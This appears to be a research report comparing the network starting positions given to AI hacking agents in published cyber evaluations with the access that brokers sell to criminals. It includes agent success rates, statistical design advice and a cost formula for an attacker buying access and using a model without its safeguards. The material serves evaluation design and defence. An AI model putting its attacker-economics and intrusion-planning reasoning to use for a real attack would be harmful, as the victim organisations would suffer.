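The imitation employees are there because attackers commonly exploit employee activity to get a first foothold in an Active Directory network. The design therefore assumes that the attacker has breached the network but not the domain.

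OpenAI's o1 did the planning and GPT-4o wrote the commands. The agent took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs. It averaged 1.8 accounts per run and took over five different accounts overall. Each account cost about $17 on average, even though more than a third of the commands were invalid. The replication report, also titled *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), lists five model combinations, all using models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are now mainly a record of what early agents could do.

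### The same testbed with a domain user's login

Dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, also used GOAD and called the design assumed breach, but gave the agent an ordinary domain user's password. The agent therefore started with what Happe and Cito had counted as a success. The login also worked in other domains because the domains trust one another. The agent also received the addresses of all five servers.

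Dos Santos tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, with NeuroSploit, his own program for directing them. With Opus 4.8, NeuroSploit took control of all three domains in 134 minutes. Across the models, it covered 96–100% of the attack techniques he checked for. He also gave three Claude Opus models the same login and tools but only a command line instead of NeuroSploit, and they covered 21–54%.

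NeuroSploit includes written instructions for 22 kinds of Active Directory work and seven multi-stage plans. These closely match the weaknesses planted in GOAD, but they might match a real company's network much less closely. The instructions are part of the agent's starting position, and they seem to be a large advantage on this testbed.

Neither study ran the same agent with and without the domain user's login, so their results don't show that the login caused the improvement since 2025. The models, the directing software and the measure of success also changed, and the time limit rose from two hours to eight.

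### A "low-privilege" start with administrator rights

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who begins with "a low-privilege foothold on a domain-joined workstation", but its two test scenarios start the agent in a stronger position. In the first, an administrator is logged in on the compromised machine, and the agent's first task includes turning off the machine's antivirus software. In the second, the agent starts with administrator rights on a jump server, a machine that staff use to reach other parts of a network.

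The network included endpoint protection for realism, but an agent with administrator rights can switch some of it off. An ordinary user normally can't, so the same software would be a bigger obstacle to someone who bought an employee's login.

Even so, the agents often failed, both when they planned for themselves and when they followed an expert's plan, although they did better with the expert's plan. The researchers mostly blame badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and mistakes in handling credentials, problems that higher privileges do little to solve.

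Research on privilege escalation usually starts the agent with an ordinary user's rights on one computer, as OpenAI's operating-system assessment did. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) treats this research as a separate field from attacks on company networks. A buyer of access might need to escalate privileges, but these tests leave out the rest of the network.

### Multi-host networks attacked from outside

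In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) started their agents outside the target. They built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The agent had a Kali Linux machine, a range of external addresses and no credentials, so it had to gain the initial access that a broker would sell before it could move further into the network.

Breaking in was easier than it would be at many companies because the designers had planted known flaws and nobody defended the networks. One network is modeled on the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax and has two vulnerable web servers in front of 48 databases. Another has no separate inner network to reach, and every machine on it has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands.

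With the helper software, Incalmo, the model chooses a general task, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and conventional programs carry it out. Incalmo includes a library of ready-made exploits and a server for controlling captured machines. It also records what the agent has discovered and suggests routes through the network. In an access profile, the exploits and the server count as tools, but the record doesn't count as knowledge because the agent builds it up during the attack.

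With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one target on 37 of the 40 networks and every target on nine. The same model with a command line and an expert-written prompt reached at least one target on only three. Each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network, and a network counted if any attempt succeeded. When the researchers removed the general tasks but kept the record and the suggested routes, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. For models of that generation, the tools mattered more than the choice of model.

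Incalmo failed on three networks that required a second scan from inside the network. The models didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan from a different place can give different results. A test that started them inside might have missed this weakness.

Newer models need less help. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench networks with standard hacking tools and without Incalmo. In one-hour sessions, it captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag on four small and medium networks. In an earlier study, Sonnet 4 with a command line reached at most 24% of the targets on any network. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of networks.

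### What happens when someone defends the network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added AI defenders and reported results on two MHBench networks. The attacker again started outside the network, with its own Kali machine and a target address but no credentials or map of it. The defenders had administrative access to the machines they protected.

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
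|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax copy, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Enterprise network, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros depend heavily on where the attacker started. Without a defender, the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defenders could secure the machines faster than that, so they shut the attacker out before it got established. If an intruder already had a program running inside, like UNC2165's tunnel, the defenders would have to find it. On the larger network, the defenders also blocked incoming connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, which a working company couldn't do to its own website.

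Results on two commercial ranges were more mixed. On a simulated technology company's network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when there was no defender. Against a defender running the same model, it needed 12 hours and took over six machines, but it still gained control of the domain. The defender had changed the passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new ones.

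The other range simulated two organisations and was much harder. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take it over. Against a defender, it captured nothing in just under seven hours. The comparison isn't quite fair because the defended run was much shorter, but undefended sessions of 4 to 11 hours had each captured between three and eight machines. The attacker also captured nothing when a smaller model defended, even though that model mostly guarded against the wrong attacks. The researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections.

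The researchers describe both ranges as post-compromise environments because they contain traces of an earlier intrusion. The attacker didn't receive the earlier intruder's access, so it still had to break in.

### A university's live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a real network of about 8,000 machines at a large research university. Seven of its 12 subnets were open to the internet, and the other five required a VPN. The ten professionals and most of the agents started with a Kali Linux machine in Google's cloud, a VPN connection, a student-level account and a list of the address ranges they could attack.

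The account is roughly equivalent to a domain user's, but the university's login system runs on Linux and few of the machines use Windows. Participants had to find and report as many weaknesses as they could, rather than take over the network as on the ranges. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. They paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours' work, and counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS.

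| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
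| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

GPT-5 appears three times with the same access, and its score ranges from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the software directing it. Anyone measuring the effect of a starting position would have to keep that software the same. The models all date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to how agents would compare with professionals now.

The starts weren't perfectly equal. The highest-scoring professional had studied the network from outside for some time before receiving the machine, and so began with more knowledge than anyone else. Incalmo, which had done so well on MHBench, found nothing in this trial. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks, but it also accepted only the list of targets as input, so it apparently started without the student account.

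The account may not have made much difference. Many of the findings, such as shared folders open to anyone and management consoles with factory passwords still set, didn't require it. The VPN could have mattered more, but readers can't tell how many findings depended on it because the addresses are hidden in the published list.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers chose four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the agent hints at five levels of detail. With the most detailed hints, it found three of the four in a single attempt each. Of the two vaguest levels, it found no weaknesses at one and a single weakness at the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS struggled more to recognise a weakness than to exploit it. If so, information about the target could help such an agent more than additional tools.

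The university's security controls were real, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. An intruder with the same account and VPN connection would not have received those approvals.

### Attackers without expertise

A buyer of access also needs the skill to use it. The research organisation RAND found that novices and more technical users almost never solved its harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and help from chatbots from August 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

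The researchers ran the agent themselves, so they didn't test whether novices could do the same. But their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges and had no company network for the agent to start inside. The study suggests that a buyer of access needs much less skill than before, but it doesn't show how far a particular kind of access would take them.

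Access left over from an earlier run can give an agent a better start than its tester intended. In one case, a model benefited from progress that a different model had made on the same target. Dos Santos avoided the problem by restoring a clean copy of GOAD before each run, and Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding it every time.

### The access profiles

The rows below leave out RAND's challenges and the single-machine research on privilege escalation.

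| Test | Network reach | Code execution on the target's machines | Credentials | Tools | Defences | Knowledge | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD without an account | The internal network | None | None | Kali Linux; no slow vulnerability scanners | Account lockouts; others unstated | Likely usernames and server addresses | 2 hours |
| GOAD with an account | The internal network | None supplied | One domain user | Kali Linux and NeuroSploit | Account lockouts; others unstated | Addresses of all five servers | 8 hours |
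| *Autonomous Adversary* | Whatever the starting machine can reach | Administrator rights on a workstation or jump server | Unstated | Mostly downloaded during the run | Endpoint protection | Naming conventions and details of the foothold | Unstated |
| MHBench with Incalmo | External addresses | None | None | Kali Linux and Incalmo | No defenders | The external address range | 75 minutes |
| Commercial ranges | Public-facing addresses | None | None | Kali Linux | Monitoring; an AI defender in some sessions | The addresses to attack | No fixed limit |
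| University network | 12 subnets, five of them through a VPN | None supplied | One student-level account | Kali Linux | Real controls, with staff approving flagged actions | The address ranges to attack | 10 hours scored |

### Why the researchers chose these starts

Happe and Cito base their choices on both realism and practicality. Like SpecterOps, they expect attackers to get in eventually and consider it more efficient to start inside. They also point out that ransomware attacks often resemble an assumed-breach exercise. They banned repeated password guessing against live accounts because real attackers avoid it, and a slow vulnerability scanner because its database took hours to download.

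Dos Santos chose a domain user's login to match standard practice in internal security tests. The agent therefore starts in the position of a hired tester, whose client supplies the account, rather than a criminal, who has to obtain one.

Singer and colleagues based some of their networks on published accounts of real attacks, including the one on Equifax. They had to invent many details because companies rarely describe their networks publicly, and they left out defenders because they regarded the work as a first step. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their defenders a full map because a real company knows its own network. They say the 30-minute head start that defenders had on the commercial ranges follows common convention.

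Lin and colleagues used a live network for realism, but practical limits determined how many participants there were and how much time they had. They don't explain why they issued a student-level account. Of these researchers, only dos Santos explains why his agent received its particular account, and his reason is unrelated to what criminals can buy.

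## Comparing advertised access with test starting positions

Brokers mostly sell logins, while many testers connect an attack machine to the network and leave the agent to find a login. Compared with a buyer, the agent therefore plausibly has more network reach, better tools and fewer defences to face, but starts with fewer credentials.

Eleven network tests can help check it: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, Zero Energy, AISI's cloud study, CyScenarioBench, the two GOAD studies, *Autonomous Adversary*, MHBench with Incalmo, the commercial ranges and the university network. Several of them have gaps in their published descriptions. The count excludes OpenAI's browser and operating-system assessments because they don't involve a company network.

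### Item by item

| Item | The eleven tests | What buyers get | Who tends to start ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Eight start with some internal access, two start outside, one unstated | Anything from a single program to most of the network | The agent, if it starts inside |
| Code execution | Two clearly start on one of the organisation's machines | A session with RDP, RDWeb or Citrix; nothing with a VPN login | The buyer, except with a VPN login |
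| Credentials | Four supply none, three an ordinary account, one administrator rights on a machine; three unstated | Usually at least one login | The buyer |
| Tools | Seven supply Kali Linux | Anything on the buyer's own computer; on a company machine, whatever the security software lets through | The agent, except against the buyer of a VPN login |
| Defences | Three report none; two have something that responds to the attacker | Often unstated | The agent, mainly because nobody responds |
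| Knowledge | From the objective alone to usernames and addresses | From the company's name to a firewall's full configuration | Neither |
| Duration | Certain until the time or tokens run out | From hours to months, with no guarantee | The agent on certainty, the buyer on length |

The evidence on network reach mostly supports the hypothesis, but only for agents that start inside the network. On GOAD, the attack machine shared a network with all five servers, whereas a buyer's VPN login may give access to only one subnet, and a Citrix login to only one program. Some VPN logins give access to most of a company's network, so their buyers start with about the same reach as the GOAD agents. Any buyer whose access works starts with more reach than the agents on MHBench and the commercial ranges, because those agents had to break in first.

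The hypothesis doesn't cover code execution, where buyers often start with an advantage over the tested agents. According to Cyberint, most listings offer access to individual users' machines. Among the tested agents, only those in AISI's cloud study and *Autonomous Adversary* clearly started on such a machine.

The agent's tools give it little advantage over the buyer of a VPN login, who can run Kali Linux for free on their own computer. That buyer can also go online for anything Kali lacks, which the agent on Zero Energy could not do. The agent has more of an advantage over buyers of RDP, RDWeb or Citrix access, who have to get their tools onto a company machine. But if they can get one tunnelling program past the security software, they too can work from their own computers. Some sellers deal with that software in advance. Rapid7 describes Exploit as a market for footholds that already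 bypass EDR, and for tools to use after the break-in.

The hypothesis is too broad on defences. Six of the eleven tests had substantial security controls or monitoring in at least some runs, but nearly all eleven lacked anyone to act on an alert. An AI defender acted on alerts in some sessions on the commercial ranges, and CyScenarioBench's monitoring tools react to the attacker. No published account of the other nine tests describes anyone cutting an agent off.

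This difference is smaller if nobody is monitoring the victim's systems either. Cyberint suggests that brokers have turned to smaller companies partly because they expect them to have weaker defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security. Many of these smaller companies may have such systems.

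It would also shrink if models became good at avoiding detection, because they would then lose less by starting on a monitored machine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* treats evasion as a separate skill, one of three areas covered by its short challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, but that total covers all three areas.

The agents kept their access for as long as the test lasted, and no rival intruder could disturb them. But the Incalmo agents had only 75 minutes and Happe and Cito's had only two hours, while many buyers would have days. Rapid7 found that sellers on RAMP emphasised long-term persistence, meaning access that survives attempts to remove it.

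### Matching accounts with the privileges on sale

An agent without an account has fewer rights than the buyer of any listing that names a privilege. Agents in Zero Energy, MHBench, the commercial ranges and Happe and Cito's version of GOAD start without one, so they have fewer rights than any of Rapid7's privilege labels describes. They also start below two levels that Cyberint found in small numbers: guest accounts, which have very limited rights, and server operators, who can log on to servers and restore files from backups.

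The comparison leaves out at least 37% of Rapid7's threads because they carry no privilege label. Some of the sellers in those threads may be offering a way to run commands on a web server without an employee's account. The percentages below are therefore shares of labels, and the shares of all threads would be smaller.

An agent given a domain user's login, as in dos Santos's test, starts with the same level of access as 42.9% of the listings Rapid7 labelled. That is clearly less access than the 32.1% that offer a domain administrator's account, and it can't be ranked against the 12.5% that offer local administrator rights. Rapid7's text does not name the access levels of the remaining 12.5%.

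Cyberint's 2024 counts differ from Rapid7's, but they can be read in two ways because the report's chart and text give different levels as the most common. The last column of the table assumes that the text is right and that the two domain levels are swapped in the chart. Cyberint charts only three levels, so the second column shows Rapid7's shares recalculated from the 294 labels at those levels.

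| Listings compared with a domain user's login | Rapid7, all labels | Rapid7, three levels only | Cyberint, by its chart | Cyberint, by its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level (domain user) | 42.9% | 49.0% | 28.6% | 36.8% |
| Higher (domain administrator) | 32.1% | 36.7% | 36.8% | 28.6% |
| Cannot be ranked (local administrator) | 12.5% | 14.3% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Level not named | 12.5% | – | – | – |

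When each total includes the same three levels, between 29% and 49% of labels match the agent's account and between 29% and 37% outrank it. The share that can't be ranked varies most, from 14% in Rapid7's data to 35% in Cyberint's. An evaluator could therefore have some confidence that about a third of the privileges on offer are higher than a domain user's, but much less about how many are equal.

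The "cannot be ranked" row also depends on what sellers mean by "local admin". If they mean a domain account with administrator rights on one machine, that account outranks an ordinary domain user. The agent's starting position would then rank below 44.6% of all Rapid7's labels and about 71% of those in Cyberint's chart.

*Autonomous Adversary* is harder to place because it gives the agent administrator rights on a machine but doesn't state what the account can do elsewhere. If those rights apply only to that machine, the agent's access matches the local administrator label (12.5% of labels in Rapid7's figures), falls below domain administrator, and can't be ranked against domain user (42.9%).

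None of the eleven tests is known to start the agent as a domain administrator. This is mostly unavoidable, because the goal is often to control a domain, and an agent that started with that control would have nothing left to do. Testers could offer such a start on a network like Zero Energy, where the agent would still have to get from one forest to another. On a single-domain network, they would need a different goal, such as finding particular data or destroying the backups. Without such changes, the test cannot represent about a third of the privileges that sellers advertise.

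### A network connection or a session

Starting an AI agent on an attack machine inside the internal network most resembles buying VPN access, which accounts for 55 offers, or 12.8% of Rapid7's access-type labels. RDP and RDWeb access is more common, with 139 offers (32.4%), and normally puts the buyer on one of the victim's own computers, subject to that computer's restrictions and monitoring.

Other figures make that ratio less certain. Cyberint's 2024 chart, which doesn't show RDWeb separately, puts RDP ahead of VPN by only about five to three, and Rapid7's own figures for late 2024 put VPN ahead. Rapid7 now sees attackers moving from VPNs to RDP, RDWeb and SSH as companies protect and monitor their VPNs more closely. If this continues, tests that start with a network connection will represent a shrinking share of the trade.

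The other 26 access types that Rapid7 found account for 54.8% of the access-type labels. Some, such as Citrix, are close to RDWeb, but others have no obvious equivalent among the tests. For victims in government, the largest sector in Rapid7's data, the most common offer was an "admin panel", usually a web page for managing a site or system. No published description of the eleven tests mentions starting from an admin panel.

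An agent with no account also only partly matches VPN access, which often comes with domain user rights. The university trial and dos Santos's study come closer to this common purchase, because both supplied an ordinary account as well as a network connection.

For Zero Energy, control of a firewall may be a better match than a VPN login, because the agent's forged connections gained some of the trust that other systems often give a firewall. But someone who bought access to a firewall might also find passwords and network details in its configuration, and the agent had neither.

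The largest gap between the market and the tests is an ordinary domain user's RDP session on a monitored Windows machine. In Rapid7's data, RDP is the most common access type and domain user the most common privilege, and sellers do combine them. No published description of the eleven tests matches this starting position. AISI's cloud study gave the agent an ordinary researcher's rights on one of the organisation's machines, but doesn't mention a Windows domain. *Autonomous Adversary* started the agent on a workstation in a Windows domain, but with administrator rights. A tester could fill the gap by giving the agent an employee's account on a standard office desktop with working EDR.

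### The $1,200 listing against Zero Energy

Cyberint's $1,200 listing and the actual starting position on Zero Energy differ on every item of the access profile. The last column gives the more likely answer where the listing omits an item.

| Item | Buyer of the $1,200 listing | Agent on Zero Energy | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Whatever the Citrix session can reach; unstated | Internal services and domain controllers, through forged connections | Probably the agent |
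| Code execution | A session on a company system | None on the company's machines | The buyer |
| Credentials | One domain user account | None | The buyer |
| Tools | The programs in the session, plus anything the buyer can get into it | Kali Linux, without internet access | The agent |
| Defences | Unstated | Endpoint protection, but nobody responding | Probably the agent |
| Knowledge | Industry, revenue and number of hosts | The objective | The buyer, slightly |
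| Duration | Unstated | The whole run | The agent |

The agent is ahead on four items and the buyer on three, but this count is a poor measure of overall advantage, since one good password can be more useful than all the software on an attack machine. The agent also knew slightly more than the entry shows. Zorz reports that the agent's objective named a particular administrator's account in the research domain, so it knew from the start that this domain existed and which account to go after.

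Suppose a buyer had paid the $1,200 for the same kind of access to Zero Energy's fictional company. They would probably have an employee's account in the corporate forest and could use it to read that forest's directory at once, which the agent could not do. But the target is in a different forest, where a corporate account has no automatic rights.

The buyer's Citrix session would probably run on a shared server. At many companies, that server could be a good place to look for an administrator's credentials once the buyer controlled it. Zero Energy's company has a separate workstation for privileged administration, so its administrators should have little reason to sign in on a server that ordinary staff use. An intruder with an employee's account would also find less on this network than on most, since AISI notes, according to Zorz, that it has no real users and none of the clutter left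 by old systems.

The agent could send traffic to the domain controllers, presumably including those of the research domain. The Citrix server must contact a domain controller in its own domain to check logins, but a firewall could block it from the research network. So on Zero Energy, an employee's login would be less useful than usual, and the agent's extra network access would be more useful.

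The login would be much more useful on GOAD, because a domain user's password there works in several domains. The same two starting positions could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two networks, even with the same model.

The Citrix setup matters as much as the network. A buyer who gets a full desktop and can run a tunnelling program on it can use their own tools as well as the account. They would then be at a disadvantage to the agent only if a firewall limits the session or someone notices them. A buyer who gets only a single program may have to break out of it before doing anything else.

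Time and money are less of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a purchased password would have to keep working for about that long. Zorz reports a median cost of $168 per run, about a seventh of the listing's price. A buyer who could use the same model without its safeguards could afford to try several times if the company didn't notice the first attempt.

### Do the tests start ahead?

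The best argument that cyber evaluations give agents a better starting position than brokers sell is that access in a test is certain. It always works, lasts until the end of the run and is not shared with other attackers. A buyer may pay for a password that the company changes the same day, or share the network with another criminal whose carelessness alerts the security team.

Test designers have also often made sure that a route exists from the agent's foothold to the goal. Writing before Zero Energy, AISI described its ranges as sequential attack chains "that begin at the point of initial network access". Brokers sell access without promising a route any further into the network, and a buyer may find that the account reaches little more than a shared printer.

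However, a planted route and the absence of defenders are properties of the network, so a buyer attacking the same range would benefit from both. A fair comparison keeps the network the same for both attackers, which removes much of the agent's apparent head start. The remaining advantages are mostly reliable access, good reach and an unmonitored attack machine. AISI planted no route on Zero Energy, so the agent's advantage there came mainly from the router error and the lack of any response. The argument also fails for MHBench and the commercial ranges, where the agent had to do the broker's work itself.

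The opposite view, that tests start with access no better than what brokers sell, is based on the credentials supplied. Four of the eleven tests supply no account. Even a domain user's login doesn't outrank any of the three main privilege levels in the listings. It equals the first, is below the second and can't be ranked against the third. Buyers can also pay for extra tools, as Albashiti's customer did.

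Buyers also have help that the tests leave out. Zorz reports AISI's view that a person steering the agent, better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results on Zero Energy. Thesis9 quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A criminal who knows Windows networks could choose the agent's next target or stop it from repeating a failed approach.

But these advantages belong to the person using the access and would help from any starting position. The privilege figures also describe what sellers advertise. At most 20% of Rapid7's threads offered a domain administrator's account, and none of the four court cases clearly involved one. Starting without a login may not hold an agent back for long, since Happe and Cito's agent took over at least one account in every two-hour run on a deliberately weak network. The view also doesn't clearly hold for every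 test, because *Autonomous Adversary* gives its agent administrator rights on a machine, which the buyer of an ordinary domain user's login lacks.

Both views assume that someone can compare the value of an account with that of an attack machine, and it may be better not to try. Under a third view, one starting position ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all seven items and better on at least one. By that rule, neither the Citrix buyer nor the agent on Zero Energy ranks above the other, and the same is true of most comparisons between an agent without an account and a buyer with a login. This also explains why people can disagree about whether the same evaluation was generous, since one person may be thinking of the tools and another of the missing password.

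Some pairs of advertised access and test starting position can be ranked. Suppose a broker had sold the same student's VPN login that the participants in the university trial received. The buyer could reach the same systems, use the same account and install the same tools. But the participants also had a list of address ranges to attack, and the university's staff approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Over the ten hours that the researchers scored, the participants were at least as well placed as the buyer on every item.

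The buyer of a VPN login has a better starting position than an agent outside the network with no account, if both have the same tools and face the same defences. The buyer can attack from outside just as the agent can, and also has the login.

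## Measuring what the starting position contributes, and choosing one

A tester can't tell from an access profile whether a login without tools is better than tools without a login, so they have to run the same attack from both positions.

### One network, five starts

A direct test would change only the starting position and keep the network, the model, the software directing the model and the budget the same. The five starting positions below cover the main kinds of access that brokers advertise, and the case of an attacker who has bought nothing. The agent always has its own attack machine, because a buyer would also have a computer.

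| Start | What the agent receives | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | The company's public addresses | Any other start, for the value of that access |
| VPN login | A connection to the internal network and a domain user's password | Outside, for the value of an ordinary login |
| Remote desktop session | The same domain user's account, on a company desktop with EDR | VPN login, for the effect of working on the victim's machine |
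| Web shell | Commands on one public web server, with the web process's rights | Outside, for the value of a first machine |
| Domain administrator | The same VPN connection, with a domain administrator's password | VPN login, for the effect of privilege alone |

Comparing two starting positions is more informative when they differ in only one respect. The VPN login and the domain administrator start differ only in the account, so a gap between their success rates measures how much the extra rights help on that network. The web shell and the VPN login differ in reach, credentials and code execution, so a gap between their success rates would have no clear cause.

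The goal must be something that no starting position already provides. Control of the domain won't work, because an agent that starts as domain administrator already has it. The Last Ones has a more suitable goal, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. That evaluation also groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones, so runs that fall short get partial credit. A comparison of starting positions should count only the milestones beyond every foothold, because otherwise the agent would score points for access that the tester gave it.

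The token budget also affects the comparison, because an agent that starts outside uses part of it to break in. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run there, about half of the 12 successes would have become failures. Under such a limit, a foothold that saved a few million tokens could raise the success rate a lot without letting the model do anything it couldn't do before. A tester can avoid this confusion by recording how many tokens the agent had used at each milestone and reporting success rates at several budgets.

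No published study appears to have run this comparison in full. The closest is AISI's plan, reported by Thesis9, to test the next version of Zero Energy both from outside and from a foothold. AISI could also run the same models on a copy of the current range with the router error corrected, and compare the results to see how much the extra network reach had helped.

Other researchers have varied different parts of the agent's position. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) added components one at a time to an agent using GPT-5.2. A layer of hacking tools raised its score on XBOW, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, from 54 to 68. On GOAD, the agent took over two machines with or without these tools. A memory that tracked stolen credentials did help there, because the agent needed those credentials to take over a fourth machine. Tools can therefore help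 a lot in one test and not at all in another, and the same is probably true of a foothold. A tester needs results from several networks before drawing a general conclusion.

### Estimating the effect in advance

A tester can also estimate how much work a foothold removes before running anything. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way of scoring the difficulty of a simulated attack step by step. On its scale, an experienced security researcher can solve a challenge that scores between 4 and 6.9, and a score of 9 or more calls for top skills. The total for an attack with *n* steps is

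total = p/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where each *s* is the score of one step and *p* is a score for planning the whole operation. The exponentials make the hardest steps count for far more than the easy ones.

Irregular applies the method to a ten-step operation that is based on the Russian espionage group APT29 and begins when a victim opens a malicious document. The operation scores 5.4 in total, with a planning score of 4.2. The hardest step is moving to a second machine, at 3.4, followed by collecting and removing data, at 3.0. The break-in can't score more than 3.0, so if it is a single step, leaving it out lowers the total by at most about 0.2. Leaving out the move to a second machine lowers the total by almost 0.4.

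For this operation, starting inside the network would matter less than starting with a foothold on two machines. But the break-in is easy here because the victim opens the document, and the scores measure difficulty for people, not for models.

The method also gives a rough idea of how much difficulty a piece of information removes. A reconnaissance step scores 0 on search scope if the tester supplies the exact address and service to attack. Searching a compromised machine for stored passwords scores 3, and mapping several linked Windows domains scores 7. Supplying a network map could therefore remove more difficulty than supplying a password.

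### What ten runs can show

Testers often can't do many runs. Ghanem said AISI usually has only a short time with a new model before its release, and the median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. The table gives exact 95% intervals for some typical results.

| Successes | Success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
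| 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. When all 12 runs succeed, the lower end is the success rate p at which p¹² equals 0.025, which is about 0.74. A perfect record on Zero Energy is therefore consistent with a model that fails one time in four.

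One version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the other in 6 of 10. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples. The same results from two different footholds would therefore be weak evidence that the better one helped. If an agent succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts from outside, it would need to succeed in 9 of 10 from inside for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold.

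A tester needs 40 to 50 runs from each start to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. With five starts and 50 runs from each, the 250 runs would cost about $42,000 at Zero Energy's median of $168 per run, which an AI company or a government institute could afford. Time is a bigger problem because the runs would take more than five months if done one after another, so the tester would need many copies of the network running side by side.

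Using many networks is more efficient. MHBench has 40, and a tester could attack each one once from outside and once from a foothold. Only the networks where the two results differ provide evidence about the effect of the start, because the others were too easy or too hard for it to matter. If the results differ on six networks and the foothold gives the better result on all six, the probability that all six would favor the same start by chance is about 3%. Testing both starts on each network also keeps differences in difficulty between networks from obscuring the effect of the start.

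Partial progress can reveal a difference between two starting positions even if no run finishes. Ghanem describes scoring runs against fixed checkpoints and using automatic graders to read the logs and summarise where agents get stuck. If every run finishes, the tester can compare the hours and tokens used instead.

### The cost of a success with bought access

Success rates from each start also determine what an attack would cost a buyer. Let *c* be the price of access, *v* the chance that it works, *r* the cost of running the model and *s* the model's success rate once inside. The buyer needs 1/v purchases on average to get one that works, which costs c/v, and then pays r for the run. If the run fails, the buyer starts again with another company, so the whole process takes 1/s rounds on average. The expected cost of one success is

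(c/v + r)/s

If access is priced at $1,000, which is near the middle of the market, and 70% of purchases work, each working purchase costs an average of $1,429. If a run then costs $168, the median for Zero Energy, and the model succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs ($1,429 + $168)/0.8, or about $2,000. Access makes up almost 90% of that. With the older GPT-6 Astra, whose median run cost $429, the total rises only to about $2,300.

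A buyer whose access survives a failed run can try again. If second attempts also succeed 80% of the time, allowing one retry lowers the cost to about $1,700.

A buyer can also use the formula to choose which access to buy. A domain administrator's account costs $8,167 on average, according to ZeroFox's figures. Even if the model always succeeded from there, each success would cost about $11,800 at the same 70% reliability. The $1,000 login costs less per success as long as the model succeeds from it more than about 13% of the time. A buyer with a capable model therefore has little reason to pay for high privileges, unless the victim is especially valuable or time is short.

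Breaking in with the model may be cheaper still. If an attack from outside also costs $168 per run, it costs less per success than the $2,000 route whenever it succeeds more than about 8% of the time. Testing agents from an outside start is therefore important for predicting whether attackers will keep needing brokers.

These figures are illustrative because the values of v and s are assumptions and Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks. The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest and the cost of getting a model without its safeguards.

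### Does cheap access justify skipping the break-in?

The argument for skipping the break-in is that it is only a small obstacle. An attacker who can't break in can buy access for $1,000 or $2,000, which is very little compared with the $1.5 million that two of Volkov's victims paid. On this view, a model that can take over a network from a purchased login is dangerous even if it can't get the login itself.

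The counterargument is that novices need more than money to buy access. Many sales happen on invitation-only forums or in private, and novices have no reputation with sellers and may not be able to tell a real offer from a fraud. A buyer who is easy to cheat has a lower v in the formula. If only 30% of purchases work instead of 70%, a success costs about $4,400, which is still affordable. But novices can't buy access at any price if no seller will deal with them.

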